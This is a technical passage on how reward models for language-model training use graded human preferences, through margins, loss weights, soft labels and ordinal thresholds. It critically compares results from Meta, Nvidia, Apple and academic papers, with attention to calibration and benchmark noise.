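| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% (0) | 54.3% (0) |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins raised accuracy most on the pairs with the clearest differences, by up to 1.6 points. Tripling the margins added at most 0.3 points at any grade of difference and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the closest pairs, so the overall average fell slightly. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. If so, margins are more useful than the half-point gain in the bottom row suggests.

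That half point is hard to interpret. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs, and each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The error on the difference between the three models could be smaller because they were all tested on the same pairs, but Meta gave no error ranges. The small margins also raised accuracy by half a point on the closest pairs, even though the margin for those pairs was zero, which left their loss unchanged. Either training on the other grades helped these pairs indirectly, or half a point is within the noise.

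Margins had a more visible effect on the scores themselves. Meta plotted the reward scores on the test set and found that margins pushed them towards two extremes, with few in the middle, and that larger margins made the split sharper. This is expected from the calibration formula, since a margin turns moderate preferences into wide gaps. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a shift and recommended more work on calibrating rewards.

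Meta also reported that its reward models were "well calibrated with human preference", based on a test in which annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and average reward rose with the rating. A model can pass this test even if the gaps between its rewards are several times too large.

Meta kept the same loss for Llama 3 in 2024 but removed the margin. It said the improvements diminished as the data grew, but published no figures. A plausible explanation is that a larger dataset contains more similar pairs, and the split of wins and losses among them already indicates how large the gaps should be.

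Meta still used the grades to filter its data. It trained the Llama 3 reward model only on pairs where annotators marked the winner as "significantly better" or "better". This left two adjacent grades out of four, so there was less variation in preference strength for a margin to capture. Meta's decision to drop the margin is therefore evidence that margins added little to a very large, filtered dataset, but it is weaker evidence about their value to a developer with ten thousand pairs.

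### Strength estimated by an ensemble

Most public preference datasets have no grades, and collecting them costs money. Several groups have therefore let models supply the margins. (Chittepu and colleagues instead derive them from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger.)

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, varying only the order of the training examples. It measured the preference strength of each pair as the gap between the two answers' rewards, averaged across the ten models. A pair in which one answer refused to give out a singer's home address and the other complied had an average gap of 9.16 in favour of the refusal. A pair whose answers were near-identical questions about a user's running plans had an average gap of 0.003.

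The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the ten models tended to favour the answer the annotator had rejected, even after training on that annotator's label. To check whether the labels or the models were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps.

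The ensemble's average therefore predicts well whether a label is right, at least as judged by GPT-4. That makes it closer to a measure of preference probability, or confidence, than of how much better one answer is. It also contains no information beyond the original labels. Averaging removes some of the randomness of individual training runs, but if all ten models overrate long answers, the margin will train the next model to favour long answers by a wide gap too.

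Wang and colleagues then used the average gap as the margin for a new reward model. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, which is presumably a misprint, because a constant there would not affect training. With the margin in its usual place inside the logarithm, a negative value reduces the effect of bad labels. For example, one mislabelled pair had an average gap of −5.86. With that margin, if the two responses have equal scores, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.003, compared with 0.5 without a margin.

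Adding margins to all the data improved accuracy, and Wang and colleagues recommend them for almost any preference data. But the model trained with margins alone otherwise behaved much like the plain one. Its accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, and its accuracy on the validation pairs relabelled by GPT-4 fluctuated strongly. When either model guided reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy moved away quickly and erratically late in training. Training was steadier when Wang and colleagues also flipped or softened the labels that the ensemble marked as unreliable. Wrong labels seem to have been the larger problem, and margins did little to address them.

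On the tenth of the data with the largest average gaps, margins alone helped only slightly. The model already separated these pairs easily, and its training loss fell towards zero while the validation loss rose. Softening the labels helped more, and combining softer labels with margins worked especially well.

### Larger margins for the harder pairs

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) tested two kinds of margin. For the first, GPT-4 sorted pairs from the same Anthropic dataset into four grades modelled on Meta's, and the grade determined the margin. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's own test pairs, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had annotated.

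The second kind of margin needs no grades. Qin and colleagues train on batches of 128 pairs and use the average reward gap in each batch as the margin, but only for pairs whose own gap is below that average. The rest keep the plain loss. For example, if four pairs have gaps of −1, 0, 1 and 4, the average is 1, and the first two pairs get a margin of 1.

The batch margin is the same for every pair that receives it, and it goes to the pairs that the model separates least, although Qin and colleagues present it as a way of estimating preference differences. Meta instead gave the largest margins to the clearest differences. If a pair has a small gap because the two answers are about equally good, or because the label is wrong, the batch margin pushes the model harder towards a difference that doesn't exist.

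Accuracy improved anyway, in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the gains were:

| Model | Plain loss | With batch margin | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 63.1% | 65.2% | 2.1 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 68.5% | 69.1% | 0.5 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 66.5% | 67.3% | 0.9 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 68.0% | 1.1 |
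| Llama, 7 billion | 71.0% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Half of the smallest model's gain comes from one dataset, where accuracy rose by 6.3 points. The largest model gained least, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off as models grow. That would fit Meta's experience with Llama 3, whose reward model was far larger than any of these.

*APLOT* (2025) also focuses its margins on difficult pairs. It computes them from how similar the two answers are in meaning and from the model's current reward gaps. The paper argues that plain training overfits the easy pairs and doesn't separate similar answers enough.

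Some margins are larger when one answer is much better than the other, while others are larger when the two answers are hard to tell apart. These can't both make the scores reflect preference strength, yet developers report better accuracy with each. At least part of the benefit therefore probably comes from something else, such as larger updates late in training, when the plain loss has almost stopped changing the scores. A rise in accuracy after adding a margin is thus weak evidence that the strength information caused it.

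### Margins from the model's own sense of the text

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a margin designed for judging role-play, where a language model speaks as a fictional character and people often disagree about quality. Its reward model scores answers but also keeps its ability to predict text. The margin is the model's prediction loss on the rejected answer minus its loss on the chosen one, so losses of 2.0 and 1.2 give a margin of 0.8. If the chosen answer is more predictable to the model, the margin is positive and training pushes the two scores apart more strongly. The margin is negative, and the push weaker, when the rejected answer is more predictable.

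This measures how well a label fits the language model's existing predictions, so it treats surprising labels as doubtful. That filters out noise, but it also gives less weight to cases where the judge is right and the model is wrong. As written, the prediction loss is summed over all the words in an answer and not divided by length. A long losing answer would therefore produce a large margin, and a long winning answer would produce a negative one, regardless of quality.

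Fang and colleagues reported an average improvement of 13 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry training, but three changes contributed to it. The training loss includes an extra term that preserves the model's ability to predict text. The model also goes through rounds of "self-evolution", in which it picks new training pairs from unlabelled data. Separate tests, which compared the scores with human preferences, allow a rough division:

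| Training method | Fidelity to the character's background | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Adaptive margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Adaptive margin and text-prediction term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, plus self-evolution | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The margin alone adds 8.5 and 6.4 points, far more than in any of the other experiments. But the baseline was unusually weak. Each model started from fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs, and on characters absent from training the plain version was right only 50.8% and 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance. A method that brings in knowledge from the underlying language model could improve on that a lot.

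The same work also compares the adaptive margin with margins taken directly from GPT-4o on general tasks, using about 80,000 training pairs. On RewardBench, the average score was 87.4% with the plain loss, 88.2% with GPT-4o's margins and 90.5% with the adaptive margin. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the averages were 66.8%, 66.2% and 68.1%, in the same order. However, the adaptive margin dropped from 85.7% to 75.0% on JudgeBench's mathematics questions.

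GPT-4o's margins are more relevant here because they are explicit ratings of how much better one answer is. They raised accuracy by 0.8 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.6 on the other. Qin and colleagues had gained 0.9 points on ordinary test pairs using GPT-4's grades, and Meta had gained half a point using human grades. So far, using explicit ratings of preference strength as margins has changed accuracy by about a point or less in either direction.

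*Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the role-play paper, describes its method in the subtitle as "dynamically calibrating" reward models. The 2025 experiments measured agreement with human preferences and benchmark accuracy, but not calibration.

### One margin for every pair

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight losses. They trained Google's open model Gemma-2-27B with each loss on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested each version on RewardBench. Two of the losses contain an explicit margin.

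The hinge loss is max(0, m − gap). Its gradient with respect to the gap has constant size until the gap reaches m and is zero after that, so here the margin really is a minimum. The squared-error loss, (gap − m)², also pulls the gap back down if it exceeds m.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
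| Squared error with a margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

Plain Bradley–Terry had the highest average of the eight. The squared-error version was slightly better on safety and reasoning but scored 5.6 points lower on ordinary chat. Liu and colleagues found that no alternative consistently improved on plain Bradley–Terry, and they did not settle why.

When several judges compare the same pair of answers and a share p prefer the first, the best gap under the hinge loss is m for every p above one half, so a 60% pair and a 90% pair end up with the same gap. Under squared error, the best gap is m(2p − 1), which is 0.2m for the 60% pair and 0.8m for the 90% pair. Squared error therefore keeps the information about preference probability, and it has a finite optimum even when each pair has a single label. RewardBench measures only accuracy, so its scores don't reflect either property.

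Liu and colleagues used one fixed m for all pairs, which treats every winner as better by the same amount. Their comparison therefore does not test whether margins that follow each pair's preference strength would help, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against margins in general. Their data could have supported that test, because nearly three quarters of the pairs came from collections in which another reward model had scored five answers to each prompt, with the best and the worst forming the pair. The difference between those two scores could have served as a separate target for each pair, which is how some search-ranking systems copy a teacher's score gaps.

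## Weighting strong preferences and turning grades into probabilities

A margin makes a reward model overconfident because it shifts the reward gap inside the loss. Two other ways of using preference strength do not shift the gap. A developer can multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, or replace the hard label with a soft label, a target probability that is near 1 for a strong preference and closer to one half for a weak one. Either method can produce a calibrated reward model, but only under conditions that real annotations may not meet.

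### Multiplying the loss by the strength

Nvidia's Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced the first method under the name scaled Bradley–Terry. With a weight w for each pair, the loss is

loss = −w · log σ(gap).

They set w to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and note that a weight of 3 is like showing the model the same pair three times. The push on the scores becomes w(1 − σ(gap)), so a weight, unlike a margin, multiplies the push by the same factor at every gap.

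Suppose many judges compare the same two answers and a share p prefer the first. Let w1 be the average weight when the first answer wins and w2 the average weight when the second wins. Votes for the first answer push the gap Δ up with total force p·w1·(1 − σ(Δ)), and votes for the second push it down with total force (1 − p)·w2·σ(Δ). The two forces balance at

Δ = log[p·w1 / ((1 − p)·w2)].

If annotators on both sides report the same average strength, the weights cancel and the model is calibrated, however large the weights are. Otherwise, the weights add log(w1/w2) to the correct reward gap. The table gives the implied preference probability, with the best gap in brackets.

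| True preference probability | w1 = w2 | w1 = 2, w2 = 1 | w1 = 1, w2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (0) | 67% (0.69) | 25% (−1.10) |
| 60% | 60% (0.41) | 75% (1.10) | 33% (−0.69) |
| 80% | 80% (1.39) | 89% (2.08) | 57% (0.29) |
| 90% | 90% (2.20) | 95% (2.89) | 75% (1.10) |

Weights can reverse a majority. If 60% of judges find the first answer slightly better and 40% find the second much better, the second gets the higher score. If margins of 1 and 3 replaced the weights, the first answer would still lead by 0.40. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes its weights of 1, 3 and 10 from INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers had GPT-4o grade the pairs. Under those weights, one judge who says "much better" outvotes nine who say "slightly better" for the other answer.

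In real data, the more popular answer probably tends to win by more, since a clear difference in quality produces both agreement and strong grades. If so, w1 exceeds w2 for most lopsided pairs, and weighting makes the model somewhat overconfident. The error is smaller than with margins because weights of 1 to 3 can shift the gap by at most log 3, or 1.10.

When each pair has only one label, the score gap still grows without limit, and the weight changes only how fast it grows. If each pair's gap could move independently, the gaps on "much better" and "slightly better" pairs would both keep growing, but the first would stay larger, with the difference settling at about 1.1. With margins of 3 and 1, the difference would settle near 2. Scaled Bradley–Terry therefore encodes preference strength only weakly in the scores.

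### Why weighting might improve accuracy

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues defend their scaled loss with an example in which annotators graded one response "much better" than the other, and the model already ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 1. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They warn that a margin loss this high on a correct prediction could lead the model to move away from that prediction.

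Training follows the slope of the loss, however, not its height, and at a gap of 1 the two slopes are almost equal.

| Gap on a "much better" pair | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Push from margin loss | Push from scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Both losses push this pair towards a wider gap, so neither would directly undo the correct ranking. They differ more on pairs the model gets badly wrong, where the scaled loss pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin loss, and on pairs it already separates well, where the margin loss keeps pushing. Weighting therefore directs training towards misranked pairs with strong preferences, which should help accuracy.

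Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also expect weighting to reduce the damage from annotation errors, because annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Slight preferences make up about 43% of the pairs with a winner in their dataset but only 20–27% of the total weight, depending on how the other pairs divide between "better" and "much better". Meta went further with Llama 3 and trained the reward model without slight preferences. If weighting helps because it reduces the effect of annotation errors, the grade is useful as a sign of how reliable a label is, and the loss would work just as well if the grade didn't measure how much better one response is.

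### The HelpSteer2-Preference experiment

To compare the losses, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 of their graded pairs. They also trained a regression model, which learns to predict the helpfulness rating that annotators gave each answer on its own. Finally, they repeated the pairwise training with the regression model as the starting point. These are the RewardBench scores:

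| Model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain, starting from regression | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin, starting from regression | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
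| Scaled, starting from regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Scaled Bradley–Terry did best from both starting points, beating the next-best pairwise loss by 1.2 and 0.7 points. It was also the only pairwise loss that improved on the regression model it started from. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss fully uses the information about preference strength.

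However, a regression model trained without any direct comparisons scored higher than every pairwise model trained from scratch, and starting from the regression model raised scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points for each pairwise loss. Separate ratings of single answers therefore helped about as much as weighting did. The ratings also contain information about preference strength, since the difference between two ratings shows roughly how far apart the answers are in quality.

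Differences of a point call for caution. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so sampling error alone is about half a point on each average. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of the model per run, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. Each figure is therefore the best of up to twelve RewardBench scores, and the table has no error ranges. The plain and margin losses tie on average but differ by 4.1 points on safety and 3.1 on reasoning, in opposite directions.

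The maintainer of RewardBench told the team that 42 prompts in their data shared at least seven consecutive words with benchmark prompts. The team removed those prompts, about 0.4% of the total, and retrained the best scaled model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. They reasonably take this as evidence that the overlap hardly mattered, but it also gives some idea of how much a trivial change to the data can move the score. The drop is a third of the scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage. The score fell to 92.7 when the team restored the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, so cleaning the data mattered about as much as changing the loss.

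The same three losses performed almost identically in direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval, which compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model, the plain, margin and scaled versions won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of comparisons, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. These differences are too small to support the conclusion of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, who rank the scaled version first and say this underlines the value of modelling preference strength.

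Nvidia nevertheless made scaled Bradley–Terry its default. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues used it for all their single-score reward models, citing the earlier result. The case for scaled Bradley–Terry rests on RewardBench, which the same paper calls "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top scores exceed 95%, and some items contain giveaways, such as mathematics problems in which the preferred and rejected answers format the final line differently. Scaled Bradley–Terry probably has a small advantage on Nvidia's data, because it did better from both starting points, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

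The team did not measure the scaled model's calibration. The final version, extrapolated further in the direction of its training, scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7. That range allows score gaps far larger than any plausible preference probability would require.

### Turning a grade into a target probability

Soft labels deal with runaway gaps directly. If q is the target probability that the recorded winner is preferred, the loss is

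loss = −q · log σ(gap) − (1 − q) · log σ(−gap).

The push is now q − σ(gap). It is positive when the model's probability is below the target, zero when they match, and negative when the probability is above the target, which shrinks the gap. The loss is lowest when the gap is log(q / (1 − q)). A label of 0.95 therefore caps the gap near 2.94, even if the pair has only one judgement and training never stops.

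Rearranging the formula gives another way to see this:

loss = −log σ(gap) + (1 − q) · gap.

The loss for a soft label is therefore the plain Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the reward gap. The penalty is 0.05 per unit of gap for a label of 0.95 and 0.35 for a label of 0.65, so it discourages wide gaps more strongly where the judge saw little difference.

Apple used this method for the language models behind its phone and computer features. Its 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes four grades like Meta's, with the targets in the table below. The last column shows the best implied probability if 80% of judges prefer the first answer, 20% prefer the second, and all of them report the same grade.

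| Grade | Soft label | Best gap if all judges agree | Implied probability after an 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 77% |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 71% |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 65% |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 59% |

When several judges label the same pair, the best gap is the log-odds of their average label, counting a vote for the second answer as 1 − q. For "slightly better", the average in the last column is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. This makes the model underconfident, because the loss counts disagreement twice, in the dissenting votes and in the softness of each label. Margins make the model overconfident instead.

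Apple says soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss, but the appendix describing the method gives no figures for the comparison. Apple's reward model also learned to predict separate grades for instruction-following, length, truthfulness and harmlessness, which the company says improved accuracy. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) described a similar recipe and reported that human graders differed on about 20–30% of preference data. If Apple's four grades were equally common and its targets were right, a second grader would disagree with the first on 20% of pairs, the lower end of that range. The targets are therefore plausible on average, though perhaps a little high, but this gives little evidence of whether each one fits its grade.

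### The condition for unbiased soft labels

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) work out when soft labels are justified. They treat each label as a random number between 0 and 1 and require that the labels for each pair average to the true preference probability. Hard labels meet this condition if the judges are a random sample of the population. For example, when 80% of people prefer the first answer, the label is 1 for 80% of judges and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.8.

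If the condition holds, soft and hard labels lead to the same result with unlimited data, because the loss is linear in the label and so only the average label affects the expected loss. Finer labels help when data are limited because they are less noisy. For example, suppose the true preference probability for a pair is 0.8. Hard labels then have a variance of 0.16. If judges can also declare a tie, labelled 0.5, then 40% ties and 60% labels of 1 give the correct average with a variance of 0.06. If the scale also includes 0.8, every judge can give that label and the variance is zero.

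Liu and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise. To compute it, one gives every training example a random sign, plus or minus, and finds the model in the class whose losses line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average of the best match over random signs and random datasets:

complexity = (1/n) · E[ max over models h of Σ εᵢ · loss(zᵢ, h) ],

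where n is the number of pairs, εᵢ is the random sign for pair i, and zᵢ is its label. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which need not be attained.) A class that can match any pattern of signs has high complexity, and its training loss is a poor guide to its loss on new data. A standard bound says that, with high probability, the true loss exceeds the training loss by no more than twice the complexity plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

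The proof that finer labels can't raise the complexity has two steps. First, for fixed signs, each model's total is a straight-line function of the labels, and the maximum of many straight lines is a convex function, one that curves upwards. Second, a finer label is an average of coarser ones. For example, a label of 0.75 is the average result of a coin that gives 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise. Averaging the inputs of a convex function can't raise its expected value (Jensen's inequality), so replacing coarse labels with finer ones can't raise the complexity.

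The theorem doesn't establish the size of the improvement, which might be zero. It also compares upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The result depends on the labels having the right average.

### Does "slightly better" mean that 75% of people agree?

The grade "slightly better" describes how much better an answer is, whereas the condition would be natural if a grade estimated how many people prefer the answer. Nearly everybody will call a summary slightly better than a copy of it with one spelling mistake. Labeling that grade 0.75 then trains the model toward a reward gap of 1.10, even though almost everyone prefers the correct version.

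The same grade can also mark a matter of taste, as it did under Nvidia's guidelines. The preference probability may then be near 50%, so no single probability fits both kinds of pair.

Liu and colleagues recognize this difficulty and propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population prefers the first answer. This makes the label a probability by definition, but annotators must then predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own. An annotator who prefers the second answer should still report 0.75 for the first if they think 75% of people would choose it. Liu and colleagues give no evidence on how well annotators can do this.

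They support the assumption with Francis Galton's account of a competition at an English fair, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Errors like these can cancel because people make them independently, but annotators who learn the meaning of a grade from the same employer may all use it too readily, and that shared error wouldn't cancel.

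A developer could measure the targets instead of assuming them, using a sample of pairs with several judgements each. For each grade, the developer calculates how often a second judge agrees with the first judge's choice. That share is a sensible target for pairs of that grade with only one judgement. The sample must not have been filtered to remove disagreement, as Nvidia's public data was, because that would make nearly every target too high.

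### Experiments with simulated labels

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on about 77,000 public preference pairs. They trained two small reward models, based on Llama (1 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and repeated each training run five times. The pairs had only hard labels, so the researchers generated new labels from the scores of a much larger reward model. They divided the gap between each pair's scores by 6.67, converted the result to a probability, and treated it as the true preference probability. They then used these probabilities to draw random labels for scales with two, three and five levels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

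| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 or 1) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding one middle option raised accuracy by more than 3 points, while accuracy varied between runs by at most about 1 point. This effect is much larger and better measured than any in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment.

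This experiment also satisfies the condition by construction, and its baseline is unusually noisy. Suppose the large model gave two answers a gap of 4, which implies a 98% preference. Dividing by 6.67 lowers this to 65%, so the simulated hard label was wrong about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues chose the divisor so that the probabilities would resemble the weak preferences common in other datasets. Their results show that soft labels help greatly when they are correct and the hard labels contain that much random noise, but not that human grades would be correct. The large model was also at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, so copying its scores more closely should help on that benchmark.

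Training on exact probabilities instead of hard labels barely improved the models' implied probabilities. Cross-entropy, which here measures how closely these match the supposedly true probabilities (lower is better), was 0.574 for Llama with hard labels and 0.571 with exact probabilities. For Gemma it was 0.571 and 0.570. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The small models learned roughly the right probabilities from hard labels drawn at the correct rates, as the Bradley–Terry theory predicts.

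A second experiment varied the share of ties among about 33,000 pairs. With no ties, Gemma's loss on held-out pairs was 6.48, which can only come from very wide gaps between scores. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Gemma's loss fell to 0.60, and Llama's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Each tie is labelled 0.5, which pulls the gap between its two scores towards zero and so limits the scale of all the scores. RewardBench accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction, except that models trained only on ties learned nothing. Soft labels would thus allow training on the near-tied pairs that Nvidia drops.

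Holding gaps near zero is a drawback if the answers do differ. In the experiments with an ensemble of ten reward models, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that soft labels reduced learning from wrong and ambiguous preferences but did not help the model tell similar answers apart. Adding a margin helped slightly with telling them apart.

### Matching a numerical difference in quality

Some datasets score each answer instead of grading the preference. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the difference between two scores into a soft label. Despite the name, the method puts no margin inside the loss. If m is the difference in quality, the target is

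q = σ(γ · m),

where γ (gamma) is a constant that the developer chooses. The best reward gap is then exactly γ · m, so the reward model learns to reproduce the score difference on a new scale.

The constant γ strongly affects the target probabilities. With γ = 0.5, answers that GPT-4 rated 10 and 7 get a target of 82%. With γ = 2.2, the target is 99.9%, and even a one-point difference gets 90%. Kim and colleagues picked γ by validation accuracy, which ignores the scale of the gaps, so it is a weak guide to which value would make the probabilities right.

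The training data was UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 10. Using the method as the reward-model loss raised the average RewardBench score from 63.6 to 65.7 for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for a seven-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained 5.3 points on hard chat but lost 6.1 on reasoning.

The calibration results come from policies trained with direct preference optimization and use the implicit rewards that this method defines. On a part of RewardBench drawn from older preference datasets, the seven-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error of 19.8% with hard labels and 9.7% with soft labels. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower error to soft labels reflecting the difference in quality between responses.

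Better accuracy may explain much of the improvement in calibration. On the same group of datasets, accuracy rose 9.4 points, from 58.3% to 67.7%, while calibration error fell 10.1 points. A model that stays equally confident but is right more often becomes better calibrated by about the amount its accuracy rises. The paper also doesn't compare its model with one trained on hard labels and then rescaled by dividing its gaps by a constant. That rescaling takes almost no effort, and the comparison would show how much of the improvement requires strength information.

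The evidence is clearer that soft labels keep the gaps from growing too large. In the third pass through the data, the average gap on held-out pairs rose sharply for the model trained with hard labels, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell. With soft labels, the gap stayed moderate and the score rose.

Kim and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which lowers every target by the same amount regardless of the grade, to test whether any kind of softening would work as well. Smoothing by 0.1 or 0.2 gave an MT-Bench score of 7.12, compared with 7.40 for hard labels and 7.53 for their own method. This suggests that varying the targets between pairs matters, not just softening them. But MT-Bench has only 160 questions, and its scores also varied a lot for other reasons. Dropping the 6% of pairs with equal ratings lowered the hard-label score from 7.40 to 6.93, a change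 several times the size of the 0.13-point gain from soft labels.

The evidence on uniform smoothing is mixed. *GRAM* (2025), which trains generative reward models, found it critical to their performance, although those models received no information about preference strength. Comparing graded labels only with hard labels can't separate the benefit of the grades from the benefit of capping the reward gaps.

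Weights and soft labels have the same practical weakness as margins because someone has to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers have no clear interpretation and need retuning whenever a dataset's grades change. They report that learning the boundaries between grades from the data works at least as well as these methods.

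## Learning the thresholds between grades of preference

Ordinal regression treats each grade of preference as a range of reward gaps. It learns the thresholds between these ranges from the data, along with the reward scores, instead of relying on numbers that a developer chose.

### From a reward gap to seven grades

Take a scale with seven grades, three in favour of each answer and one in the middle for no preference. Six thresholds separate them. Suppose these lie at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If judges were perfectly consistent, a reward gap of 1.2 would always produce "slightly better", because 1.2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Real judgements vary, so the model adds random noise to the gap before comparing it with the thresholds. If the noise follows a logistic curve, the chance that a judgement lands below a threshold ζ (zeta) is

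P(below ζ) = σ(ζ − gap).

The probability of a grade is this value at the grade's upper threshold minus the value at its lower threshold. Statisticians call this the cumulative logit model. The table shows the calculation for a gap of 1.2.

| Grade for the first answer | Range of gaps | Chance of landing below the upper threshold | Probability of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Below −3 | σ(−4.2) = 1.5% | 1.5% |
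| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | σ(−2.7) = 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | σ(−1.7) = 15.4% | 9.1% |
| No preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(−0.7) = 33.2% | 17.7% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | σ(0.3) = 57.4% | 24.3% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | σ(1.8) = 85.8% | 28.4% |
| Much better | Above 3 | 100% | 14.2% |

The most probable grade is "better", even though the gap lies in the range for "slightly better", because the range for "better" is wider. Choosing the most probable grade can therefore give a different prediction from choosing the grade whose range contains the gap, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent.

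The first answer wins in 67% of judgements and the second in 15%. The first answer therefore wins 81% of the judgements that have a winner, but the plain Bradley–Terry formula gives 77% for a score gap of 1.2. Calculating a preference probability from an ordinal model therefore requires its thresholds as well as its scores.

### Origins in product tests and questionnaires

The simplest version has two thresholds and three outcomes: win, tie and loss. Rao and Kupper proposed it in 1967 as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. They reasoned that a judge who can't detect a small difference will declare a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of a win in this model as σ(gap − α), where α is the threshold for a win. The paper assumes that two equally good answers tie half the time, which makes α equal to log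 3, or about 1.10.

Unlike the Rao–Kupper model, Davidson's 1970 model of ties keeps the ratio of wins to losses at the Bradley–Terry value, so the first answer in the example would still win 77% of the judgements that aren't ties.

*Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (Tutz, 1986) extended the approach to any number of grades, with ties as a special case. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) applied it to a 1950s experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-grade scale. Agresti's model reduces to Bradley–Terry with two grades and to Rao–Kupper with three.

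The fitted thresholds were 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 on either side of zero. The best and worst ribbons had an estimated gap of 1.94, which gives these predictions for the 30 secretaries:

| | Strongly prefer best | Moderately | Mildly | No preference | Mildly prefer worst | Moderately | Strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 12 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
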